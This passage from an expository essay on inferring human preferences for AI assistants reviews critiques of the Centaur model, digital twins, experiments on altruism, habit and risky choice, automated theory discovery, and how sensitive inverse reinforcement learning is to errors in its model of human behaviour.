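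At publication, Binz said that other researchers needed to validate Centaur, according to Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Several groups tried, and many of their objections concern the claim that it is a step toward a theory of the mind. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, as reported in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on a standard two-step decision task with no special training, given only information about the task's structure. They conclude that matching people's choices is no evidence of working the way people do. Pirolli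 (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees Centaur as heading toward "a unified model of behavior sans cognition," which is close to what someone who wants predictions and no theory is looking for.

Other objections matter even if prediction is the only goal. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to press J every time. Centaur's predictions did not follow the new instruction, and they still matched the original participants' choices better than the specialised models' predictions did. On two of the four tasks, Centaur still beat those models when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past key presses. It did best with the full text, so it was using some of the other information, but Liu and Ding suspected that much of its success came from superficial patterns in people's responses.

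Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this suspicion more widely in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the text across 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept about 84% of what they had gained over guessing, much as Liu and Ding would expect. But when Oh and Gobet replaced what participants had seen and been told with phrases like "some points", the predictions became worse than chance. So the models rely on the content of the experiments, and past key presses are enough to predict behaviour in only a few tasks. This answers the charge that the models use shortcuts fairly well, at least for models of this type.

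Predicting a person's choices one at a time is also easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and they swap after 50 rounds. A model that always repeats the participant's last choice will predict most rounds correctly, because people mostly stick with a machine, but it would never switch if it played alone. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play this game based on its own earlier choices. In some runs it stayed with the first machine long after the swap, and on average it adapted less well than the ordinary Llama, which was worse at predicting people's choices. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not reproduce this. That partly conflicts with Binz and colleagues, who had reported human-like scores and exploration in the same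 game. An assistant acting for the woman would be like Centaur playing alone, since each of its choices would affect the situation it faced next.

### Copies of particular people

Centaur learned from the thousands of people in Psych-101, but that dataset has little information about how they differ. An assistant needs to know what this woman would choose. A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as one particular person would, using what that person has said before.

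Park and colleagues made the best-known set of twins, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the interviews to a language model, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, as each person. Because people don't answer such surveys the same way twice, they also had the participants retake it two weeks later, and divided each twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the twin scores 68/80, or 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives 85% as the actual result, compared with about 70% for twins based only on demographic facts such as age and sex.

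Later twins have scored about as well on average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a set that matched 71.7% of people's answers, or about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But these twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, meaning the differences in behaviour when researchers change the conditions of an experiment. An assistant needs to predict these differences, because it has to know how the woman's choice would change if it did something else.

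A model can also be accurate on average without capturing individuals. Suppose most people score between 2.5 and 3.5 on a personality scale from 1 to 5. A digital twin that gives everybody a 3 will be within half a point for all of those people, but will contain no information about anyone. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test published in November, found that many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers, and that low average error was not evidence that they had captured the person. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only in some respects.

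Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, may not do better. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to be a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people on a larger successor to Psych-101 and found that this stage consistently made the models' choices less like human ones. The gap was wider in newer models, even though the versions without post-training kept getting better at matching people.

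So today's twins predict someone's survey answers fairly well, but they are much worse at showing how she differs from other people or how she would respond to a change. *Identity from the Outside* adds that nobody has shown that the twins would convince a person's close friends or stay accurate over years. These are limits of current systems, and better data may remove some of them.

### Copying the weakness too

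Even if better data does remove them and the assistant has a perfect twin of the woman, the twin's answer will change between morning and evening, as hers does, and both answers will be accurate. The designers have to choose what time of day the assistant asks, and in doing so they take a side, just as they would with a theory. A higher accuracy score won't help them choose, because it requires the twin to reproduce her lapses as faithfully as her plans.

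Developers could try to train the lapses out. Post-training already seems to do some of this, since early language models showed many human biases and later ones tend to give more rational answers. But developers have to decide which of a person's habits are biases. If they train the twin to stop eating cake in the evening, they are treating the person's evening choice as a mistake and adopting a theory of her motivation, even if they don't mean to.

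An AI that imitates people may not need to be free of their weaknesses. A reader of Armstrong's agenda suggested training a language model to imitate a person's inner monologue, then using it to simulate a team of researchers who could work on AI safety without time pressure. The simulated researchers wouldn't need more stable preferences than real ones have. This seems reasonable for work that people already trust each other to do, since we have long experience with human faults and know roughly how to check for them.

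That experience covers people with human limits. Turchin points out that many wants developed under scarcity, social pressure and the limits of the body, and may not be safe without them. A fox in a henhouse kills all the chickens because it never evolved a reason to stop. The woman stops wanting cake when she is full, but an AI that copied her taste and ordered the groceries would not have that limit. Designers could also copy the limits set by her stomach and her friends, but they would need to know which ones matter, and that again depends on what motivates her.

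### Wants that nobody has shown

People also have many preferences they have never had occasion to show. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, so nothing he has done reveals this preference. He uses the term *value generalization problem* for the difficulty of predicting such preferences from the limited sample that people reveal. Two accounts of a person's values may fit everything she has ever shown and still disagree about all the rest.

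Statistics can fill some of the gaps. As de Font-Reaulx notes, Spotify can predict whether a listener will like a band she has never heard, because millions of other people have heard it. This method works badly when a choice depends on very personal circumstances, and not at all when nobody has faced anything like it. The problem also grows with a system's power. Unlike a system that only picks songs, one that could change the world in new ways would have to be right about outcomes that have never occurred.

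Suppose the woman moves into a flat of her own, and the assistant offers her a cupboard with a timed lock. If she wants to be healthy or free of temptation, she will probably set it. If she asked for the lock only to impress her housemates, she won't. Her old records don't show which motive she had, because someone was always there to hear her ask. Records of other people who live alone might help, since many people do, but they wouldn't help the assistant decide whether to copy her mind into a computer, which no one has done.

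Centaur's success on new tasks is some evidence that a model can predict behaviour beyond its training data, but those tasks were still laboratory games and puzzles. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that this ability is more limited. On experiments like those in the training data, all fourteen of their models beat the best model without the extra training, but only three did on eighteen experiments from outside it. Larger models did better on those eighteen, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off, so models that are much larger still might generalise further. Oh and Gobet trust their models' estimates of how predictable people are only for the kinds of experiment that the training covered.

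De Font-Reaulx's own solution is to infer wants from other wants. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health. In general, he computes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o makes more or less likely. For example, let flu be worth −100 to someone who believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about the vaccine for its own sake, it is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her. If she believed herself immune, it would be worth nothing. A system that recorded only that she had chosen the vaccine might conclude that she enjoys injections.

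This is a sensible way to handle new cases, and it probably covers most of the catastrophes people would want an AI to avoid, since these would destroy nearly everything anyone values. But it still depends on a theory. It assumes that people want things largely because of what they expect to follow, and it requires knowing what they want for its own sake. The lock's value could come from the woman's health, from relief from craving or from her housemates' good opinion, and the formula would work equally well with any of these.

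Turchin draws a different conclusion. The plan to learn people's values assumes that values are much simpler than the minds that have them. If they aren't, no summary will predict what a person wants in an unfamiliar situation, and only a copy of the whole mind will. With such a copy, an AI assistant would need no formula for new cases, because it could ask the copy. The answer might still depend on how the question was worded, as Turchin expects of people. But unlike a person, a copy could be reset after each answer and asked the same question in a hundred different wordings. If the answers mostly agreed, that would be decent evidence of a preference, and if they didn't, the assistant would at least know it had no clear instruction to follow.

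## Whether experiments have separated rival theories

Researchers have to tell theories of motivation apart by studying real people, because nobody has a copy of a mind to question. Watching the same people for longer helps very little when the theories make similar predictions.

### Where the theories disagree

Suppose one theory gives the woman an 80% chance of eating the cake on any evening, a rival gives 78%, and the 80% theory is right. Each time she eats the cake, the odds in its favour change by a factor of 0.80/0.78. Each time she doesn't, they change by a factor of 0.20/0.22. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the average gain per evening is

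0.80 × ln(0.80/0.78) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.22) ≈ 0.0203 − 0.0191 = 0.0012.

An observer who starts at even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 needs a total gain of ln 20, or about 3. On average that takes about 2,500 evenings, or nearly seven years of dinners. After that many evenings, there is still roughly a one in nine chance that the record favours the wrong theory.

Now take the timed lock in the flat where she lives alone. Suppose she has an 80% chance of setting it on any evening if she wants to be healthy, and a 30% chance on the display theory. If the health theory is right, the average gain is

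0.80 × ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.70) ≈ 0.785 − 0.251 = 0.534,

and six evenings are enough. So an experimenter should look for situations where the theories clearly disagree.

The calculation assumes that her choices on different evenings are independent, and that theorists on both sides fix their figures in advance. If a display theorist decides afterwards that she was imagining an audience, and raises the 30% to 80%, the six evenings no longer help decide between the theories. Theorists make similar revisions in nearly every dispute below.

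### Why people help

Batson, who had studied the hurried seminarians with Darley, spent much of his career on whether people ever help others for the others' sake. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) restates his hypothesis that they do when they feel empathic concern, an emotion focused on someone in need. The main rival theory was that people help in order to end their own distress at watching someone suffer. Both theories predict that an upset onlooker who can't get away will help, but their predictions differ for one who can easily leave.

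In 1981 Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. (Elaine was an actress and received no shocks.) To vary empathy, the experimenters told half the students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and the other half that hers were very different. Some students could leave after two rounds of shocks, and others had to watch all ten. The experimenter then asked the students whether they would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. The table shows how many agreed.

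| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike them | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine like them | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

If people help only to end their own distress, an easy exit should reduce helping in both rows. It did so only among students who had little in common with Elaine. A second experiment gave 48 women a placebo pill. Those who thought it made them feel warm and sympathetic attributed their concern to the pill and noticed mainly their distress, while those who thought it caused unease noticed mainly their concern. With an easy exit, 10 of the 12 who felt mainly concern offered to help, compared with 4 of the 12 who felt mainly distress. With a difficult exit, the figures were 7 and 9. The groups were small, but the easy-exit results are hard to reconcile with distress as the only motive.

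The idea that helping is selfish survived because its defenders proposed other selfish motives. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Their evidence was that empathic participants who had just received unexpected money or praise helped no more than others, and those who believed a pill had frozen their mood helped less. Batson and others then looked for situations where people with this motive, or several similar ones, would behave differently from people acting out of concern for others.

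| Proposed selfish motive | Test | Result for empathic participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cheering oneself up | They expect a film that will lift their mood anyway | They still helped |
| Avoiding guilt | They learn that most people asked before them refused | They still helped |
| Feeling proud of helping | Someone else solves the problem first | They were pleased anyway |
| Escaping the memory | They expect a training session to erase it | They still helped |
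| Sharing the victim's joy | They can hear an update, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of good news | Their choices didn't follow the predicted pattern |

The last test comes from *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw judged the support for Batson's hypothesis impressive, though they argued that people help from several motives rather than one.

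Cialdini's group later proposed that people help those they feel at one with. When participants imagined helping strangers, friends and relatives, this sense of oneness predicted their willingness to help, and once the researchers controlled for oneness, concern didn't improve the prediction. Batson's group replied with experiments in which concern did increase helping and oneness didn't explain the increase. In 2010, the philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reviewed the dispute and concluded that Batson had made great progress in ruling out particular selfish motives but hadn't shown that altruism exists, partly because a mixture of such motives might still explain the results.

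The experiments ruled out the theory that people help only to escape their own distress, and they made several replacements unlikely, but oneness and mixed motives remain possible explanations. The remaining dispute would matter less to an assistant than the part Batson settled. If distress were the only motive, the assistant could help an upset viewer just as well by switching off the screen as by getting help for Elaine. But a viewer who feels concern or oneness wants someone to help Elaine.

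### Planning, habit or confusion

The dispute over habit is about how people turn wants into actions. It matters for inference because an act someone repeats from habit is weaker evidence of what she wants now. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues published the two-step task, which became the standard test. In a later version, the player chooses between two magic carpets, each of which usually flies to its own mountain but sometimes lands on the other one. She then chooses between two lamps on that mountain, and the genie inside may give her a gold coin. The chances of a coin drift slowly, so she has to keep learning. *Active inference and the two-step task* gives the probability of the likely destination as 70% in the usual design.

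Suppose carpet A, which usually flies to the blue mountain, lands on the pink one, and the player wins a coin there. Habit makes her more likely to choose A again, because it strengthens whatever she did before the reward. Planning makes her more likely to choose carpet B, because B is the better way to get back to the pink mountain. Only these rare flights separate the theories, since after an ordinary flight both habit and planning favour repeating a rewarded choice.

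Daw's 17 participants used both habit and planning. A reward generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was weaker after a rare transition. Neither habit nor planning alone fitted the data, so researchers adopted a hybrid model with a weight w, where 0 means only habit and 1 means only planning. Many laboratories then measured w in different groups, including people with compulsive disorders.

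Feher da Silva and Hare (2019) challenged the hybrid, arguing that people in this task mainly plan. They write in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they had set out to study habits, but in their first data, rewards sometimes made players less likely to repeat a choice, which neither theory could explain. They concluded that the players had misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story that gave a cause for each event. On average, players who heard the story behaved almost like pure planners.

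Their simulations showed that an agent that only plans, but has a wrong idea of the game, can look like a mixture of planning and habit. For example, a player who believes that carpet A brings luck will choose it again after a win, wherever it landed. The standard analysis would count this choice as habit, even though she made it by planning from a false belief.

The new instructions didn't resolve the question. The carpet experiment had only 24 players. When researchers in Madrid repeated it with 59 students, they found the familiar mixture, and excluding the students who failed questions about the rules made little difference. In another group of 59, the options stayed in the same places on the screen, which should make it easier to form a habit of pressing one key. One analysis showed stronger signs of habit in this group, but the estimate of w barely changed.

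Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that the opposite error is also possible, because habit-like strategies can look like planning in some versions of the task. Another rival theory is that people plan, but choose whole sequences of actions at once and then carry them out automatically. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, designed two experiments to distinguish this from reward-driven habit and found evidence of both.

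Results from the two-step task rule out the theory that people playing it act purely from habit, and the theory that they purely plan with a correct understanding of the game. People might still be purely planning with a mistaken understanding, which the standard data can't distinguish from a real habit. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to find out how each player believes the game works.

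### Ten thousand gambles

Risky choice gives theorists a much easier job, because they can write down everything the chooser sees. The simplest theory values a gamble by multiplying each payoff x by its probability p and adding up the results. Expected utility theory replaces x with u(x), the value the person places on the payoff. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces p with a weight π(p):

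V = Σ u(x) · π(p).

In prospect theory, losses also count for more than equal gains, and people give too much weight to small probabilities. Suppose u(x) is x to the power 0.88, and someone chooses between a certain dollar and a 1% chance of $100. The gamble's expected utility is 0.01 × 57.5, or about 0.58, against 1 for the dollar, so she takes the dollar. But if she treats the 1% as 5.5%, the gamble is worth about 3.2, and she takes the gamble.

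*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. The researchers trained neural networks to find the best possible u and π for each theory, instead of testing only the formulas that theorists had published. A theory could therefore lose because its structure was wrong, but not because someone had picked a poor curve. The table shows how often each model predicted the majority's choice on pairs outside its training data.

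| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Network with no psychological constraints | 84.81% |

Prospect theory beat expected utility by only 9 pairs of gambles in a thousand, probably because the two theories make the same prediction for most pairs. Kahneman and Tversky had argued for prospect theory using problems chosen to show where the predictions differ. The largest gain came from dropping an assumption that both theories share, that people value each gamble without regard to the other one on offer. None of the 21 other published theories that Peterson and colleagues tested beat prospect theory, although some of them do take the other gamble into account.

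Peterson and colleagues then revised the old theories into a mixture model. It has two utility functions, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two ways of weighting probabilities, one of which exaggerates small ones. The two gambles on offer determine how much the model uses each. If one gamble is plainly better, the model instead predicts a fixed chance that people take it. The mixture predicts choices almost as well as the unconstrained network, so prospect theory still describes what people do with some gambles.

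Prospect theory had done worse in earlier prediction contests. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that no version of it reached the top ten in the 2015 contest. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared prospect theory with BEAST, a model in which people combine expected value with a few imagined outcomes and try to avoid regret. The study scored each model by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. BEAST scored about 15 and the best version of prospect theory about 7. But on Peterson's much larger dataset BEAST did worse than the unconstrained network, so the ranking depends partly on how much data there is. In the main track of Plonsky's 2018 contest, which had 60 test problems, 14 submissions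 were not significantly worse than the winner.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that when predicting laboratory choices, a network trained on the large online dataset had more than three times the error of one trained on laboratory data. The online participants were much more likely than the laboratory participants to choose a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative. The laboratory-trained network predicted the online choices better when the researchers assumed that 27.6% of the online participants were guessing and added some noise to everyone else's choices. This closed more than half of the gap between the two networks.

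If 27.6% of people choose between two gambles at random and the rest choose the better one, only 86% of people will end up choosing the better one. The mixture of theories, especially its rule for plainly better gambles, may therefore partly capture bored online workers choosing at random. An assistant that learned from such data might mistake this for an occasional preference for less money.

The evidence against valuing each gamble separately still looks fairly strong, since Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with 1,000 new problems and new participants. But Thomas and colleagues showed that nobody can yet tell how much of the remaining pattern is preference and how much is noise. More data of the same kind would probably not help, since new online participants may guess just as often. Games between two people may raise similar questions. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues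 (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in such games and found that a neural network again predicts better than the leading theories (*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*).

### A driver who ignores the ice

People can also choose badly because they never noticed something. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or she may not have taken the ice into account. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an observer who assumes full attention could explain a driver who overlooked the ice by attributing unusual wants to her.

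The simulation placed a car on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a cone lost 10 and hitting a parked car lost 100. Ice carried no penalty, but the car had a 40% chance of slipping sideways on it. The simulated driver first chose which objects to keep in mind by weighing the value of a better plan against the effort of tracking each object, with a bias toward ignoring ice. It then made the best possible plan for a road containing only the objects it had chosen.

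Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 of the driver's trips and gave them to an inverse reinforcement learning system. To make the job easy, they told the system the true rewards. It could then add a bonus for driving on ice, a further bonus for ice between two cones, random errors and a different discount rate. Even the best combination imitated the driver poorly. The original crossed the two icy patches between the cones about equally often, while the imitation mostly used one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. This is probably because the imitation planned for the risk of slipping, which the original driver left out of its plan, so any bonus had to outweigh that risk to draw the imitation onto the ice.

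This rules out the explanations in that family for that road, but not every possible reward function. A reward set separately for every action in every square could match how often the driver took each one, much as the greedy planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof matches anyone's behavior. But such a reward would describe only one stretch of road and predict nothing about the next, so moving the ice would be a good test of it.

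Because the experimenters knew the rewards, they could also infer attention from behaviour. They recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, in ten traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. Dangerous biases may be the hardest to detect. On the grid, a bias toward ignoring parked cars was harder to detect than one toward ignoring cones, because the penalty for a crash is so large that even a biased driver usually keeps the parked cars in mind.

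All these drivers were simulated, and each kept the same objects in mind for a whole trip, whereas real drivers notice things partway through. The observer also knew what the drivers wanted, and inferring wants and attention together remains an open problem. If the woman takes the cake when there is fruit at the back of the fridge, an assistant can't assume it knows what she wants or whether she noticed the fruit.

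### Theories and experiments designed by AI

AI systems have begun to propose theories of this kind. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a program that searches through formulas, and the program rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory from Peterson's gambles. Its version of prospect theory matched the majority's choice on 82.4% of problems, almost exactly the figure for Peterson's neural version. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained language models to predict risky choices and explain them in words. The explanations referred to prospect theory in 113 problems, far more often than to utility theory. This is weak evidence for prospect theory, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about it.

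Systems that also run experiments are a bigger change. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto-Psych, in which AI agents write theories as programs, pay people online to take part in experiments, and revise the theories that fail. It chooses questions by *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely, an evening for which they predict 80% and 78% should provide about 0.0004 bits, while one for which they predict 80% and 30% should provide about 0.19 bits, more than 400 times as much.

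In one set of experiments, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. Auto-Psych started with four theories from the literature, and in each of three runs it found a new theory that predicted the judgements much better. The best theory combines ideas from the older ones, such as the belief that random sequences switch between heads and tails more than they really do. It is far more complicated, with 17 parameters for the group and 6 for each person, while none of the published theories had more than 7. Prystawski and colleagues removed parts of their models and found that much of the complexity was needed.

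AutoCog works in a similar way, but it maintains two theories and looks for experiments where they predict different results. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used it to study how people choose between two products based on ratings from experts of differing reliability. It started with two established theories. In *Take-the-Best*, people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product. In the weighted theory, they add up all the ratings, giving more weight to reliable experts. Over five cycles, AutoCog ran ten experiments on 250 people, and the error of its best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097.

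After ten experiments designed to force a decision, two theories remained, and neither was one of the original two. In one, people raise each expert's reliability to some power before adding up the ratings. Suppose an expert with a reliability of 0.9 prefers one product, and two experts at 0.7 and 0.6 prefer the other. With a power of 1, as in the weighted theory, the pair's choice wins by 1.3 to 0.9. With a power of 5, the single expert's choice wins by 0.59 to 0.25, as in Take-the-Best. Both original theories are therefore special cases of this one. In the other remaining theory, people switch between Take-the-Best and a weighted sum from one choice to the next.

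AutoCog also generated the hypothesis that people become less sensitive to differences between ratings as the ratings get higher. Jagadish and colleagues preregistered this prediction and confirmed it with new participants, which is better evidence than any improvement in fit.

Both teams also tested their systems on simulated people whose strategies they knew. AutoCog usually recovered the strategy, even some that no psychologist would propose, but it did worse when the choices were noisy. It needed 20 cycles instead of five to approximate odd strategies such as going against the majority of experts. So it probably favours familiar theories, as one would expect of a system built on language models. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that automated search has a more basic limit, because it can produce different programs with identical behaviour. It recommends further constraints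 on the search.

### Rivalries that experiments can settle

Experiments test a theory well when it says that behaviour depends on something an experimenter can remove. Batson gave people a way out, and the researchers who separated wanting from liking removed dopamine. In both cases the behaviour continued, which counted against the simple theory.

They do less well against a theory that can fit almost any result. Suppose the woman, living alone, sets the lock on five evenings out of six. The probability of this result is 39% under a theory that put her chance at 80% each evening, and 1% under a theory that put it at 30%, so the second theory loses by about 39 to 1. But suppose the display theorist had said only that her chance might be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. That version gives each count from none to six the same probability, one in seven, and loses to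 the 80% theory by less than 3 to 1. Vagueness still counts against a theory, but a vague theory takes many more results to discredit, which is much the same reason "People are selfish" has lasted so long.

When both theories are partly right, researchers tend to combine them after testing them. Habit and planning were combined using a weight between 0 and 1, prospect theory became part of a mixture, and AutoCog represented Take-the-Best as a large exponent. The remaining question is how much each process contributes in a given person and situation. An assistant may find that more useful than knowing which theory won, if someone has measured it for the person the assistant serves.

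No experiment can decide between some rival theories. If two theories give the same probabilities in every situation, each choice adds ln 1, which is 0, to the log odds, so no number of dinners will bring the odds to 20 to 1. For this reason, experiments can't settle whether the woman's morning or evening ranking is the mistake.

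## Whether a nearly right theory gives nearly right preferences

Even a theory that fits every experiment will be slightly wrong about some particular woman. Armstrong hoped that an adequate theory would still yield adequate preferences. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied mathematically whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to only a small error in the inferred preferences. One group proved that it does under conditions that seem fairly natural, while another proved that most models in use lack this guarantee. The two results are compatible, and which of them matters in the kitchen depends on how much information the assistant already has about what the woman wants.

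### What counts as a small error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determined how many dinners an observer would need to tell two theories apart. The error is 0 for a perfect model, and 0.0012 if the woman eats cake on 80% of evenings and the model predicts 78%.

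To compute this measure, one gives the assumed planner the person's true reward function and checks how closely its choices match hers. A model can fail this test badly and still fit her record. One example is the *noisily rational* model, the usual one in this field, which assumes that people choose better options more often. In its simplest form, if one option is worth d more than another, the odds of choosing it are e^d to 1. The model fits the woman's evenings well if it assumes she loves cake. But if the present-bias theory is right, and fruit is really worth 10 to her in total and cake 8, then the model with those values predicts cake on only 12% of evenings. She actually eats cake whenever she can, so the error is about 2.1, well over a thousand times as large as in the first case.

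Nearly consistent theories may therefore be far apart in this sense, and a good fit is no evidence that the model's error is small. A guarantee for nearly right models would help an assistant that had the right kind of theory with slightly wrong numbers, but it would not help one choose between present bias and display as explanations.

### When small errors stay small

Let θ be a list of numbers that describes the reward function. The main positive result of Hong and colleagues, their Theorem 3, is

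average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The average is over the sets of observations the person might produce. The result holds if her behaviour and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least c. Such a curve can't fall and then rise again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding.

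Let θ be a single number measuring how much more the woman values cake than fruit. The noisily rational model predicts cake on 78% of evenings at her true θ, which is therefore about 1.27. She actually eats it on 80%, so the assistant infers a θ of 1.39, a squared error of 0.0146. Between those two values c is 0.16, so the theorem limits the squared error to 12.5 × 0.0012, or about 0.015, which is close to the actual error.

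It guarantees much less for someone who nearly always does the same thing. If the model predicts cake on 99% of evenings and she eats it on 99.9%, the model error is only 0.0067, but the assistant infers a θ of 6.9 when the truth is 4.6. The model error is about six times as large as in the first case, while the squared error is more than 350 times as large. The assistant still knows that she prefers cake, but it badly overestimates how much, which matters once it has to weigh cake against something else. The woman in the kitchen, who always gives in, is such a case.

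Log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which moving up from the central square is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who often moves up might have a low θ or a high one, and a slight change in how often she moves up could shift the estimate between the low range and the high one.

Their Theorem 2 shows how large the error in the inferred preferences can be without the condition when actions vary continuously, such as how large a slice to cut. Suppose the assistant sees the woman cut one slice of 143.27 grams and infers that she loves cake. In fact she dislikes it, but she is oddly attracted to slices extremely close to 143.27 grams. The range is so narrow that she almost never hits it, so her behaviour as a whole is nearly what the model predicts for someone who dislikes cake. The assistant happened to see the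 exception. For any model and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues construct a person like this, with a model error as small as one likes and a squared error in θ above half the largest possible. That figure is too high in some cases. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the system infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed a quarter, though that is still a serious error.

More observations don't help in the theorem, because the person can have a quirk at every one of them, though this coincidence becomes less plausible as the observations increase. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, and they are surely right.

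They also work out what their positive result implies for particular mistakes. If the model has the discount factor γ and the person has γ′, the model error is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

This limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake when the mistake is small, but it can still be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6, which is larger than the error of the model that left out present bias altogether. The actual error may be well below the limit, but a designer would need to know the discount factor far more precisely for the limit to be useful.

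### Games with a known goal

In their experiments, Hong and colleagues had the system infer one unknown number. They began with three small maps of 8 by 4 squares, where the unknown was the reward for reaching a goal. The maps also contained lava and a nearer stopping place with a smaller reward. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, while others cared too little about the future. On all three maps, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the error in the system's model of the demonstrator.

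Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The system had to infer where the pad was. One set of demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines, and another was still learning the game because the researchers had cut their training short. The results were much the same.

For a test on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people from the laboratory play Lunar Lander, then trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually blended in the network. As the model came closer to how people played, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved.

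This is encouraging, but the test is easy. Blending the wrong model with the right one moves it straight toward the right one, whereas a psychologist who revises a theory may fix one bias and miss two others. The experimenters had also reduced what each player wanted to a single position on the ground. Nobody does this for an assistant that has to learn what someone wants for dinner, and it would be even harder to do for what someone wants from life.

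### Loans that cancel out

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) placed no restriction on the reward function and asked which mistakes still leave the system with exactly the right ranking of policies. The noisily rational model still gives this ranking if its only mistake is the amount of noise, but not if the discount factor or the assumed *dynamics* (what each action leads to) are wrong. Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right ranking, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this can't be guaranteed.

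The reason is a way of changing rewards called *potential shaping*. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then replace the reward R for each step with

R′ = R + γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

This works like a loan in which the agent receives extra reward on entering a state and returns it with interest on leaving. The discount factor γ sets the interest at the only rate that makes the loan's net value zero, whatever its size, so the agent has no reason to change her behaviour.

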